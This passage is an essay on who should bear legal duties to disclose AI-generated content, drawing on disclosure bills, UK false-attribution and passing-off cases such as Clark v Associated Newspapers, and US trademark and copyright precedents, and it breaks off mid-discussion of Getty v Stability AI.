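# Who Should Have to Disclose AI-Generated Content: Developers, Deployers or Users

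## The parties, the kinds of disclosure and the question of who must disclose

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. ChatGPT made them widely known in late 2022, and legislators in the United States and the European Union have since drafted dozens of rules requiring someone to disclose that content came from such a system. The rules are usually meant to address election falsehoods, fraud and deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events). In *AI Watermarking*, a review of this legislation, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note that people caused nearly all of these harms long before AI, and that policymakers seldom work out how disclosure would reduce them.

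A disclosure rule must also specify who has to disclose. The duty could fall on the company that made the AI system, the person who typed the prompt, the magazine that printed the output or the social network that carried it to readers. Courts have long dealt with the similar question of who is responsible when a work is published under the wrong name, and their decisions offer a way to compare these options.

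### From the model to the reader

The chain begins with the developer, the company that makes an AI system or offers one under its own name, which EU law calls the "provider". Often there are two developers: one trains the model, the program that generates the content, and another builds an app on top of it and sells subscriptions. The deployer is an organisation or professional, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency, that uses an AI system in its work and decides what to do with the output. The user is the person who types the prompt. The platform is a service that distributes what others have made, such as a social network or an online shop. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run, complicate the start of the chain because the company that trained the model may have no contact with whoever is running it.

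One firm can hold several of these roles. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses Google as an example. Google develops models, runs the Gemini app on top of them and supplies training data through YouTube, which is also a platform. The paper's framework is meant to help legislators regulate each role, whichever company fills it.

Individuals change roles too. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity (Sekwenz, 2026, *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*). A freelance copywriter with a paid subscription is therefore a deployer at work, but only a user when asking for a personal birthday poem. A firm that builds a chatbot and writes its own advertising with it is both provider and deployer. The European Commission's guidelines allow for this, according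 to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advert from an agency and has no control over how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Hosting services fall outside the Act, though the guidelines strongly encourage them to preserve marks and labels.

"Deployer" can refer to different parties. *Mapping AI Policy* uses "application deployer" for the company that builds the app, which EU law would normally treat as a provider. So two people who agree that "deployers should label" may have different parties in mind.

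### Labels, watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

A visible label is a notice that people can perceive without tools, such as a line under a headline, an icon on a photograph or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. A machine-readable mark is a signal in the content or its file that software can detect. It informs people only when a program reads it and someone shows them the result. California law calls the label a "manifest" disclosure and the mark a "latent" one.

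A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Some watermarks are perceptible and work as labels, such as the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on its AI images. Others are imperceptible and can be found only with an algorithm. A language model generally has several acceptable next words to choose from, so the usual way to watermark text is to tilt those choices slightly with a secret key, so that a long passage contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. There is no room for this when the model must answer with a single vowel or quote the first sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Fábrega and colleagues report that text watermarks can typically carry only a few bits of information, enough to mark text as AI-made but not to record a tool, a date and a version number. Signed metadata can hold all of that in a record attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes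 later tampering. The leading standard is C2PA, which comes from a coalition that Adobe founded in 2019 and appears to the public as Content Credentials. A detector is software that looks for a mark. Many watermark detectors need the secret key, so outsiders have to trust whoever holds it to report honestly. A classifier examines unmarked content and guesses from its features whether AI made it, with a high risk of wrongly identifying human writing as AI-made. OpenAI released one and later withdrew it.

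### One column, two bylines

Suppose a subscriber to a writing app asks it for a newspaper column on rent control. The app passes the prompt to a model that another company developed and returns an eight-hundred-word column. The subscriber sends the column to a magazine, which prints it, and a social network carries the magazine's post to readers. The magazine might print the column under the name of a real columnist who did not write it (the borrowed-name case) or under the subscriber's name, as if the subscriber had written it (the own-name case).

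AI played the same part in both cases, but the false statement is different, and so is the person it hurts. In the borrowed-name case, the columnist's name is on opinions they may not hold, and they would have the same grievance if a human ghostwriter had produced the text. The own-name case has no such victim, since the subscriber is happy with the byline, but the reader, and perhaps the magazine, believes something false. Hiding the use of AI can also be profitable. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article about art and entertainment, observes that American copyright covers only human-authored work, so a producer who admits to using AI may lose the ability to charge for the result.

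The definitions are also hard to apply to this example. Under EU law, a subscriber who sells the column counts as a deployer because they are acting professionally, but a hobbyist who gives it away probably does not. The magazine looks like a deployer too, unless it had no say in how the subscriber used AI, in which case it is more like the advertiser who leaves such decisions to an agency.

### Knowledge, cost and reach

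Three questions help decide which party should have to disclose: who knows that AI was used, who can disclose most cheaply, and who can be found and penalised.

The subscriber knows much more than the other parties. The app company and the model's developer can know that their system produced the words, but not that a magazine has printed them, under whose name, or whether the subscriber rewrote half of them first. *Mapping AI Policy* argues more generally that parties further down the chain have more context, and that rules binding upstream parties are blunter. But the magazine may not know how the column was written, and the social network is even less likely to know. Users can also be unaware that they are using AI, because, as Fábrega and colleagues point out, spelling correction and phone cameras now routinely apply it, sometimes without the person noticing.

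Tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already has a theory for assigning responsibility by cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks the book as the most important in tort theory in half a century. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) developed the idea further in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, define the least-cost avoider as the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. They write that the law should minimise *l*(*x*, *y*) + *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are what two parties spend on care and *l* is the expected loss given that spending. Suppose a misleading column does 100 units of harm, the developer can mark it for 1, the subscriber can label it for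 3, and either step would prevent the harm. The total cost is lowest, at 1, if only the developer acts. It is 4 if both act and 100 if neither does.

That calculation assumes that either step is enough on its own. If the label informs readers and the mark catches subscribers who leave the label off, the two steps support each other, and making only one party responsible is a mistake.

Even when a precaution by one party would be enough, liability for harm may not lead either party to take it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when neither party knows the other's costs, care by one lowers the expected liability of both, so each has a reason to leave the precaution to the other. They call this a "tragedy of common safety" and propose a fine for breaking a rule of conduct, whether or not harm follows. California's disclosure law imposes this kind of penalty, at $5,000 per violation.

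They also credit the scholar Gilles with a distinction between the party best placed to weigh costs and benefits and the party best placed to act on that assessment. With AI content, these can easily be different parties. A developer can mark every output automatically, but an editor is better able to judge whether a particular column needs a label.

People who accept the test still disagree about its result. *Mapping AI Policy* considers a user who relies on false medical advice from an AI system, and finds that the developer, the deployer, the platform and the user could each have prevented the harm at some cost. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* uses the same test to argue that a securities firm with a compliance team is better placed to prevent breaches than the developer of the generic model it uses. A magazine with an editorial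 staff resembles that firm, but an individual subscriber does not.

Choosing the wrong party to disclose matters less where the parties can bargain easily, because they can then shift the burden between themselves (Kennedy and Fisher, 2006, *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*). The magazine can put an AI clause in its contract with contributors, but the reader has no practical way to bargain with the model's developer.

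According to Pardolesi and Tassone's summary in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi included the administrative cost of running the system, so it matters how easily a regulator can reach each party. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction, compliance that someone can observe, and an agency with the money and expertise to act. The likelihood of punishment deters far more than its severity. The magazine has a masthead and an address, and large developers are few, but subscribers are numerous and often hard to identify. The byline also affects whether a violation is detected. In the borrowed-name case, the columnist is likely to see the column and complain, which alerts the agency at no expense. In the own-name case, nobody has the same incentive to complain, and the page itself shows nothing wrong.

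### How lawmakers have divided the duty

Fábrega and colleagues searched legislative trackers and EU repositories for the period from January 2022 to 3 January 2025 and found 43 bills and laws: 32 from 18 American states, 10 from the US Congress, and the EU AI Act. Only seven had become law, and most of the rest lapsed when the legislative session ended. Of the 43, 26 place the duty to disclose on those who use AI, including five of the seven enacted, and 14 place it on developers. The EU AI Act belongs to both groups because its Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers. Four texts only instruct agencies to develop standards. The review has no category for duties on platforms. It counts companies and political campaigns as "users" along with private individuals, so the 26 texts cover both deployers and users.

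All of the user duties apply to a particular context, most often elections and political advertising, which account for 17 bills, while the developer duties apply to content in general. Much of this difference arises because a developer cannot tell a campaign leaflet from a school exercise at the moment of generation, so a rule for developers has to cover more or less everything. A rule for users that covered everything would reach a great many people, and Fábrega and colleagues warn that user duties already raise problems of enforcement, anonymity and free expression. Louisiana's governor vetoed one such bill partly on First Amendment grounds. Confining the duty to political advertising leaves a much smaller set of speakers, most of whom have something to lose by not complying.

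Neither design suits the party it regulates very well. The developer bills tend to require a disclosure on every output, which is technically impossible if taken literally, because an output can be as short as a single vowel. Only two of the 14 bills that require invisible disclosure mention how to detect it. Colorado's law requires users to embed metadata that identifies the tool and the time of creation, which most users can't do but developers could do easily.

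The count covers a first wave of legislative proposals, ends in January 2025, and gives the same weight to a state election statute as to an EU-wide regulation. California's law, which covers developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, had an operative date of 2 August 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Generative AI Disclaimers*. The EU's transparency duties apply from the same day, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Of the seven enacted laws, these two have the widest reach and are the only ones that bind developers.

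## What false attribution and moral rights law says about a wrong name on a work

Copyright protects an author's financial interest in a work and can be sold, while moral rights protect a personal interest that the author keeps after the sale. The international basis for moral rights is Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty of 1886 that most countries have joined. It requires member states to let authors "claim authorship of the work" and object to any distortion or mutilation that would harm their honour or reputation (quoted in Blakeney and Macmillan, *Journalistic Parody and Moral Rights under Australian Copyright Law*). Lawyers call these the rights of attribution and integrity.

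Both rights belong to somebody who made the work, so Article 6bis does not cover a person, like the columnist in the borrowed-name case, whose name appears on a text they had no part in. Britain gave that person a claim before it had a general law of moral rights. The Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* traces the "tort of misattribution" to section 43 of the Copyright Act 1956. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* kept it as section 84, alongside a separate right to be identified as the author of one's own work.

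The right to be identified has many exceptions. *Moral rights*, a guide from the British artists' rights organisation DACS, lists newspapers and other periodicals among them, along with artwork that a computer generated without a human author. British law therefore gives nobody a right to a credit on a wholly AI-made picture, but section 84, which covers false attribution, has no such exception.

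### Section 84, act by act

Section 84 gives "a person" the right not to have a work falsely attributed to them, whereas section 77 of the same Act gives the author of a "copyright" work the right to be identified. A claimant under section 84 therefore need not have written anything, and the falsely attributed text need not be in copyright, which matters because the copyright status of AI output is often doubtful. A court would still have to accept that an AI-written column is a "literary work", but this should not be difficult because the Act already contains rules for computer-generated literary works.

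An attribution is any statement, express or implied, about who the author is. *Moore v News of the World* (1972), the leading case before the 1988 Act, involved an implied one. The newspaper ran an article about the singer Dorothy Squires's marriage to the actor Roger Moore, headed "by Dorothy Squires talking to Weston Taylor". Taylor, a journalist, had written it in the first person, as Squires. The jury found that the article was falsely presented as hers. According to Blakeney and Macmillan, Squires won only £100 for the false attribution, but £4,300 for defamation, because the article also made her look embittered and unprincipled.

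Whether a defendant must know that the name is false depends on what they did. Someone who issues copies of a work to the public with a false name on them, or exhibits a falsely attributed artwork, infringes the right even if they believed the name was correct. Someone who performs a text in public or communicates it to the public infringes only if they knew or had reason to believe the attribution was false. The same condition applies to a business that possesses, sells, hires out or distributes copies. Section 84 also covers posters and other material that repeat the false name in connection with publication or performance.

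A magazine that publishes on paper and online oddly faces a different rule for each. "Issuing copies" ordinarily refers to physical copies, so the strict rule covers the printed issue. The web version is more naturally a communication to the public, so the magazine would be liable for it only if it knew or had reason to know that the attribution was false.

Two further provisions fit AI well, though Parliament wrote them decades ago. A dealer infringes by knowingly selling an altered artwork as the artist's unaltered work, which would cover a gallery that edits a photograph with AI and sells it as the original. Falsely presenting a text as an adaptation of someone's work, such as an invented "abridgement" of a novelist's book, is also an infringement.

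Section 84 does not mention how the text was produced. It applies equally to text written by a human forger and text generated by a language model, and in both cases the named person's consent removes the wrong.

### Alan Clark's secret diary

*Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998) best shows how a false name and a true disclosure interact. Alan Clark was a Conservative politician whose published *Diaries* had sold about 240,000 copies by 1996. In January 1997, the day after he was selected as a parliamentary candidate, the London *Evening Standard* ran a parody of the diaries, written by one of its journalists, Peter Bradshaw. Clark did not complain. Four days later the paper offered him £60,000 a year for a weekly column. Clark wanted £100,000, and the talks ended. On 27 March the paper began a weekly series called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary".

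Each instalment carried Clark's photograph and had the title in the largest type. Below the title, a short introduction in the next largest type named Bradshaw in capitals and explained that he was imagining what Clark might write. The diary entry followed in smaller print. Clark sued in May, and the paper kept publishing the series up to and during the trial.

Clark relied on section 84 and on passing off, the common-law wrong of damaging someone's goodwill by misrepresenting goods or services as theirs. The case note *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* explains that the two claims have different tests. Under section 84, Mr Justice Lightman had to find the single meaning that a reasonable reader would take from the page, an approach that comes from defamation law. For passing off, it was enough that the page misled a substantial number of readers more than momentarily,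 even if many others saw the joke.

The defence argued that only a small minority of readers could be misled, The Independent's *In the courts* reported. According to The Independent, Clark's barrister replied that the title and photograph amounted to a false attribution, which the introduction did not clear up. *Clark scores a victory* (Marks, 1998) reported that Clark also produced 22 witnesses whom the column had fooled, three of them Conservative MPs. The judge ruled that the paper could not defend itself by saying that more careful or more literate readers would have understood. Many people skimmed the *Standard* on the way home from work. He found that the "dominant message" of the page as a whole was that Clark was the author, and that the introduction was too weak to correct this for skim-readers. He said he had reached that view without needing the witnesses.

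Clark won on both claims. O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, records that the court granted an injunction against publishing the parodies in their existing form and ordered an inquiry to set the damages. The newspaper also had to pay Clark's costs, and Marks put its total legal bill at about £250,000.

The defendant was the publisher. Bradshaw had written every word, but the judge blamed the format, and newspapers have more say than their contributors over headlines, photographs and type sizes.

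Lightman stressed that the paper could continue to parody Clark as long as it stopped attributing the work to him and made it "sufficiently clear" that Bradshaw was the author. The Irish Times's *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name* similarly reports that the column could not continue unless the paper made clear that Clark was not the author. Neither report mentions a required type size or wording. The judgment cited earlier cases on false trade descriptions. In one, the court accepted that an express disclaimer can neutralise a false description. In another, a disclaimer did not protect a car dealer who had falsified an odometer. The paper's editor, Max Hastings, announced that the next column would be headlined "Not Alan Clark's Diary", which put the correction where the false message had been, and that Clark's eyes would be blacked out in the photograph.

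This was one judge's decision about one newspaper page, and the outcome depends heavily on the audience. Blakeney and Macmillan think the same column would have been safe in the satirical magazine *Private Eye*, because its readers expect spoofs. Even so, the case gives strong reason to doubt that a small AI notice would correct a misleading byline. The *Standard*'s disclosure was accurate, specific and near the top of the page, but it still failed to correct the byline. A line reading "produced with AI assistance" at the foot of a column, under a real columnist's name and photograph, would be a much weaker disclosure.

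### Other countries

Few other legal systems give the falsely named person a claim as direct as section 84. Australian law comes closest, but under section 190(1) of its Copyright Act 1968, the duty not to put another person's name on a work was owed to the work's author. When the Australian Parliament replaced the old provisions in 2000 with a full set of moral rights in Part IX of the Act, it again gave the right against false attribution to the author. An Australian columnist whose name appeared on a chatbot's text would probably have to sue for passing off or defamation instead.

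In France, moral rights are perpetual and inalienable, and only natural persons can be authors, except of collective works (Bambauer and Woods, 2024, *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*). A ghostwriter can therefore sell a manuscript but not the right to be recognised as its author, so a promise of silence is never entirely secure. A chatbot has no moral rights to assert, so using one carries no such risk. France also has an 1895 criminal law on art fraud, which made it an offence to put a usurped name on a painting, sculpture, drawing, engraving or piece of music. Under such a law, a prosecutor can protect buyers without waiting for the artist to sue. But the list omits literary texts, and a person who signs with their own name has not usurped anyone else's.

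The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 but has resisted Article 6bis. Congress at first maintained that existing law was sufficient, then passed the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets the creators of certain works of fine art claim authorship of their works and keep their names off works they did not make. The Act does not protect writers. Bambauer and Woods call it "exceedingly narrow" and report a consensus that it does not meet the country's treaty obligations.

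American trademark law does not fill the gap. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War, and Dastar edited the footage and sold it under its own label without crediting Fox. In *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected Fox's claim that this was a false statement of origin. The subscriber in the own-name case has a stronger position than Dastar had, because no human wrote the text the subscriber takes credit for.

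In 1988 Congress imposed a labelling duty to protect authors' reputations. Anyone distributing a materially altered version of a film on the National Film Registry, including a colourised one, had to label it prominently and state that the original creators had not taken part in the alteration. The duty fell on the distributor, much as an AI disclosure rule might fall on a deployer. Congress repealed it four years later, despite advice from the Register of Copyrights to expand filmmakers' moral rights.

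In Canada, an attribution right may give even a real author little protection. The facts come from Justice Locke's reasons in *French v. Royal Canadian Legion (Dominion Command)* (2024). Leonard French designed the Poppy Puppy, a toy Dalmatian with poppies for spots, and sold 150,000 of them to the Legion, a veterans' organisation, in 2003. From 2004 to 2021 the Legion's catalogue stated that the Legion had developed the toy. French lost, although the Legion did not dispute on appeal that this statement was false.

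This result follows from two provisions of the Canadian Copyright Act. An author's right to be associated with a work exists only "in connection with" an act that copyright reserves to its owner, such as reproduction. And once an owner has authorised more than fifty copies of a useful article, others may reproduce its design without infringing copyright or moral rights. So the Legion had a defence if the catalogue statement accompanied a reproduction of the toy, and French had no attribution right to infringe if it did not. The Legion was not liable "either way", according to the Federal Court of Appeal's headnote. The Supreme Court of Canada refused leave to appeal in October 2024. *"Poppy Puppy" Appeal Dismissed*, a commentary by Larose, Winegust and Aucoin (2024), suggests that designers of useful articles may have no right of attribution.

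A newspaper column is not a useful article, so the defence for mass-produced designs would not apply to it. The other half of the reasoning applies more widely. In Canada, a false claim of authorship infringes this right only if it accompanies a use of the work that copyright law controls.

### The columnist and the subscriber

Under British law, the columnist in the borrowed-name case can sue. The magazine that printed the column is liable even if it honestly believed the byline was correct, which makes sense because it could have called the columnist before printing. The social network would be liable, if at all, only once it knew or had reason to believe that the name was false, and a complaint from the columnist would normally give it that reason. A subscriber who posts the column online under the columnist's name could also be liable, because they know the name is false. The case against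 the subscriber is much weaker if they only sent the text to the magazine and an editor added the name.

The developer of the writing app is not liable under section 84, because it supplied words without a name. That changes if the product attaches a name. The 2026 lawsuit over Grammarly's "expert" reviews concerns AI text that appeared under the names of real writers. On similar facts, a British court would probably treat the developer as the one making the attribution. The court would still have to decide whether users thought the named writers had written the comments or took the names to describe the kind of advice on offer. *Clark* suggests that the screen layout would matter more than the small print.

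Jane Friedman's experience in 2023 is closer to the columnist's. Friedman, an American writer on the publishing business, found books for sale on Amazon under her name that she had not written and believed to be AI-generated. By her account, Amazon asked for a trademark registration number and closed the complaint when she had none. It removed the books after she went public. An online shop that kept selling such books after a credible complaint would have difficulty defending a claim under section 84, which does not require a trademark. Artists face the same problem. Geddes's *The New Art Forgers* describes how the New York artist Tomer Hanuka discovered 400 AI images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for digital collectibles.

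An AI label is neither necessary nor sufficient to correct a false attribution. If the magazine removes the columnist's name, the columnist no longer has a claim, even if readers never learn that a machine wrote the text. If it keeps the name and adds a discreet AI notice, the claim probably survives.

When a subscriber puts their own name on text the model generated, nobody has a claim. The subscriber wants the byline, the model has no legal personality, and its developer did not write the text in any ordinary sense. The byline may even be correct under British law, because the 1988 Act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work as its author. It is debatable whether that person is the subscriber or the app company. But even if it is the company, section 84 protects only a person whose name someone has falsely used, and nobody has used the company's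 name.

The law of false attribution cannot support a general duty to disclose AI use, because it protects people from being falsely named as authors, and most AI-written texts don't falsely name anyone. It could support a narrower rule against AI content that falsely bears a real person's name, but section 84 already prohibits this whether or not AI was used.

### Readers and ghostwriters

A reasonable objection to this conclusion is that readers are also misled when subscribers put their own names on the work. Both of Clark's claims depended on what readers believed, so readers' mistaken belief should arguably matter in the subscriber's case too.

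In *Clark*, the readers' mistake was evidence of a wrong done to Clark. The readers could not have sued under section 84, and Clark could have made the deception lawful by agreeing to it. Celebrity memoirs work the same way. The celebrity consents to the byline and the ghostwriter agrees to stay in the background, while the reader believes something false and has no claim under this branch of law.

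Geddes makes the best case for taking readers' interests more seriously. She argues that accurate attribution helps audiences as well as creators by making it easier for people to find work they like, improving the public's ability to judge art, limiting misinformation and satisfying a demand for authentic work. She also points out that people who want to support human authors cannot do so if they cannot tell which works were made by humans. That last argument applies to the own-name case even if every writer is content with the byline.

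Geddes proposes a different remedy. She wants Congress to create an attribution right specific to AI, under which an output's metadata would disclose the copyrighted works in the training data. Consumers who liked a style could then find the artists behind it. This would give the own-name case the claimants it lacks, namely the authors whose work trained the model. But they object to receiving no credit, and a notice reading "made with AI" would not credit them. The duty would also have to fall on developers, because the subscriber doesn't know what the model was trained on. Metadata is also unlikely to reach readers of a plain-text column, which people copy and paste without its file.

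Bambauer and Woods expect American attempts to give artists moral rights over AI content to fail, because Congress and the courts have repeatedly cut back such rights. They recommend that reformers argue from economic consequences instead of authors' natural rights, and that they use trademark law, which still allows claims for false affiliation. Their history of American copyright is persuasive, but their prediction is less certain. By their own count, 38 states recognise some form of a right of publicity, which controls the use of a person's name, image or likeness, so American lawmakers are willing to protect identity when the claim concerns money or celebrity. A false affiliation claim also requires somebody with whom the work is falsely affiliated, so it would help Friedman and Hanuka but would do nothing about the subscriber's column.

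Even the disclosure bill that Bambauer and Woods discuss centers on the person being imitated. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, reintroduced in the House of Representatives in 2023, would require notices on technological representations of speech or conduct that could cause perceptible harm, to alert viewers that they are watching an impersonation.

A supporter of general AI disclosure therefore has to explain why readers should be entitled to know about the chatbot when they have never been entitled to know about the ghostwriter. One plausible reason is that a ghostwriter can check facts and refuse to write something. Another is that ghostwriters are too expensive to fill a magazine's inbox with thousands of columns. Some readers may also care more about whether a human wrote a text than about which human did. These reasons concern protecting readers, so they support a law that treats misleading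 the public as the wrong itself.

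## What passing-off law says about misleading the public

Passing off comes closer than section 84 to a law against misleading the public, because the claimant has to show that the defendant misled customers or was likely to. English judges developed it to stop traders from selling their own goods as a rival's. But the right to sue belongs to the rival, so a customer who bought the wrong goods has to rely on contract or consumer law.

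### Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage

A claimant must prove goodwill, misrepresentation and damage. Goodwill is the power of a business to attract customers through its name or reputation. A misrepresentation is a false message, in words or appearance, that leads people to connect the defendant's goods or services with the claimant. Damage is harm to the goodwill, such as lost sales or a reputation for poor work.

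The columnist in the borrowed-name case can probably prove all three. Someone who regularly sells columns under their own name has goodwill in it, much as Alan Clark had in his name as a diarist. Readers will take the byline to mean that the columnist wrote the piece. The columnist may still be able to prove damage if the AI column is good, because the magazine used the name without paying for it and courts have accepted a lost fee as damage. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station sent advertisers a brochure with a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, altered to replace the mobile phone in his hand with a radio marked with the station's name. Irvine won, and the Court of Appeal later put his damages at £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement. The station used ordinary photo editing, and a court would have no reason to treat an AI-made image differently.

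*The dilemma of the deepfake* (2025), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that English law has no general "image right". A celebrity who wants to stop a deepfake through a passing-off claim must therefore show goodwill, which requires actively trading on their image in the UK, for example through endorsement deals, and not just being famous. The fake must also be convincing enough for people to believe the endorsement is real. The singer Rihanna met this test in 2015 against Topshop, which had sold T-shirts using a photograph of her with the photographer's permission but not hers.

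The goodwill requirement excludes most of the people whom AI imitates. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, reports that women who are not celebrities are the most frequent targets of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Few of them sell endorsements. A retired teacher whose name appears on a chatbot's opinion piece would also lack the goodwill for a passing-off claim, though section 84 does not require it. Bosher concludes that passing off, intellectual property, defamation and criminal law do not deal adequately with the harm. She proposes a personality right that everyone would have automatically, could not waive, and would keep for 70 years after death. This right would protect people whom somebody else has replicated, so it would not cover a subscriber who signs their own name to a chatbot's text.

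A defendant can be liable without knowing that the message was false. The magazine could face an injunction even if it honestly believed that the columnist had written the piece. A subscriber who sold it to the magazine as the columnist's work would be liable too, since the magazine is a customer. But the defendant must be a trader acting in the course of trade. Someone who posts a fake column for amusement is therefore probably not liable, and would also fall outside the EU's definition of a deployer.

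### Taking credit for another's work

A trader commits ordinary passing off by putting someone else's name on their own goods, and reverse passing off by putting their own name on someone else's. The leading English example of reverse passing off is *Bristol Conservatories v Conservatories Custom Built* (1989), in which a firm's salesmen showed customers photographs of conservatories a rival had built as samples of the firm's own work. The Court of Appeal restored a claim that a lower court had struck out. The salesmen were using the rival's credit for the conservatories to win orders.

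The subscriber in the own-name case does something similar by showing a magazine work that they did not write. The developer is the nearest equivalent to the rival builder, but its claim would be weak. Developers commonly assign any rights they have in the output to the customer, as OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 did. Strictly, that does not settle the matter, because passing off protects goodwill, which the developer keeps when it gives up the text. In practice, a company that sells a writing tool and hands over the writing would have little ground to complain about losing the credit. It would also struggle to prove damage, because the magazine's readers were unlikely to be buying a writing app. The developer would have a stronger claim against another software company that demonstrated the developer's model to customers as its own.

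OpenAI's terms also forbade customers to present AI output as human-made. The developer could therefore accuse the subscriber of breaking the contract and close the account. But it has little commercial reason to look for such customers, and readers cannot enforce a contract they are not party to.

A human columnist who lost the commission to the subscriber has suffered damage, but the subscriber said nothing false about that columnist or their work. Winning business by deceit is passing off only if the deceit exploits or injures the claimant's own goodwill.

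American law is narrower still. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits false statements about the "origin" of goods. In *Dastar*, the case about the re-edited war series, the Supreme Court read "origin" to mean the producer of the physical goods on sale, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had manufactured its own videotapes, so it was their origin. It would have been liable if it had bought Fox's tapes and put its own label on them. The Court worried that a broader reading would give authors a kind of perpetual copyright and force manufacturers to trace everyone who had contributed to a work. The tracing problem is much greater for text from a language model, which draws on the writing of millions of people.

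*Dastar* left open claims under the Lanham Act's ban on advertising that misdescribes the nature or qualities of goods, so a subscriber who advertised columns as "written without AI" could be liable. In *Lexmark v Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited such suits to plaintiffs with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales. The reader would not qualify, but the columnist who lost work might, even though they would have no claim for passing off in English law. A subscriber who simply signs the column makes no advertising claim about how they wrote it.

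### Supplying the means to deceive

Developers have so far mostly escaped liability for passing off. English law can sometimes hold a person liable for equipping others to deceive, and the leading modern authority is the Court of Appeal's *British Telecommunications Plc & Ors v One In A Million Ltd* (1998). Two dealers had registered domain names such as marksandspencer.com and bt.org, hoping to sell them, and had offered burgerking.co.uk to Burger King for £25,000. They had not set up any fake shops, but the court still granted injunctions because it could restrain anyone who made or held an "instrument of fraud", now often called an instrument of deception, for themselves or others to use.

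A name so similar to a trader's that it will inherently lead to passing off is an instrument of fraud, whatever the defendant intended. For a less obvious name, the court considers how similar the names are, the kind of trade, the defendant's intention and the other circumstances. If the defendant meant to appropriate a trader's goodwill, or to help someone else do so, the court will infer that this is likely to happen.

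A system that produces unmarked text is not inherently an instrument of fraud. A stranger to Marks & Spencer had no plausible honest use for marksandspencer.com, whereas people use unmarked text for emails, minutes, recipes and many other things that deceive nobody. The text also does not resemble any particular trader's name or goods. A supporter of developer duties could reply that the company knows some customers will pass the output off as their own writing, and could cheaply have added a machine-readable mark. That is a good argument for legislation, but knowing that a general-purpose product can help people deceive others falls well short of intending to take someone's goodwill.

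Timing is a further problem, because subscribers know they are buying AI text, and only the magazine and its readers are misled, later. In the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith noted that passing off arguably does not extend to confusion after the sale. The case law makes an exception only where the buyer wants the goods in order to mislead someone else and the seller deliberately exploits that intention.

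Some AI products would satisfy that exception. An app that offered to write "a new column by" any of a list of living columnists, bylines included, would exploit those columnists' goodwill, and its menu would make that purpose plain. The exception would also cover a voice-cloning service that advertised a named actor's voice for use in commercials without the actor's consent. A tool that promises to make AI text undetectable has a worse purpose than an ordinary chatbot, but it has no particular trader as its victim, which passing off requires.

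The American equivalent is contributory liability. In *Inwood v Ives* (1982), generic drug makers had copied the capsule colours of a branded medicine, and some pharmacists dispensed the copies under the brand name. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for such infringement if it intentionally induces it or continues to supply someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. Lower courts have since required knowledge of particular infringers. Tiffany lost against eBay in 2010 because eBay knew only in general that some sellers' jewellery was counterfeit.

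For copyright, the Supreme Court has now dropped the part of that test that depends on continuing to supply. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers after receiving notices that those customers were pirating music. On 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The decision was unanimous, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision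 in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor, writing separately, would have kept the older material contribution test and left room for other forms of secondary liability.

*Cox* is a copyright decision, so *Inwood* still governs trademark claims, though defendants will no doubt argue that the same rule should apply to both. Suppose the columnist has a trademark in their name and complains to the app company that a particular account keeps producing columns under it. If the company does nothing, it could be liable under *Inwood*, but it would have a good defence under a rule like the one in *Cox*. Neither rule helps the columnist in the own-name case, because contributory liability depends on somebody else's infringement and the subscriber has not infringed anyone's trademark.

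### Getty's stamp on Stability's pictures

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is the closest an English court has come to deciding who is responsible for a false sign of origin in AI output. Getty, a picture agency, protects its photographs with a visible watermark bearing its name. Stability AI offers Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on data that included Getty's watermarked pictures, and some of the generated images carried an imitation of the watermark. These images therefore bore a sign associated with real photography, whereas an AI label would have identified them as artificial.

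Stability argued that the images resulted from the user's actions and were not its own commercial statements (Sookman, 2025, *Trademark infringement and AI the Getty and Cohere cases*). It relied on European decisions that had excused intermediaries. In those cases, the courts found that Google did not itself use a trademark when it let advertisers buy the mark as a search keyword, and that Amazon did not use one by storing another seller's perfume.

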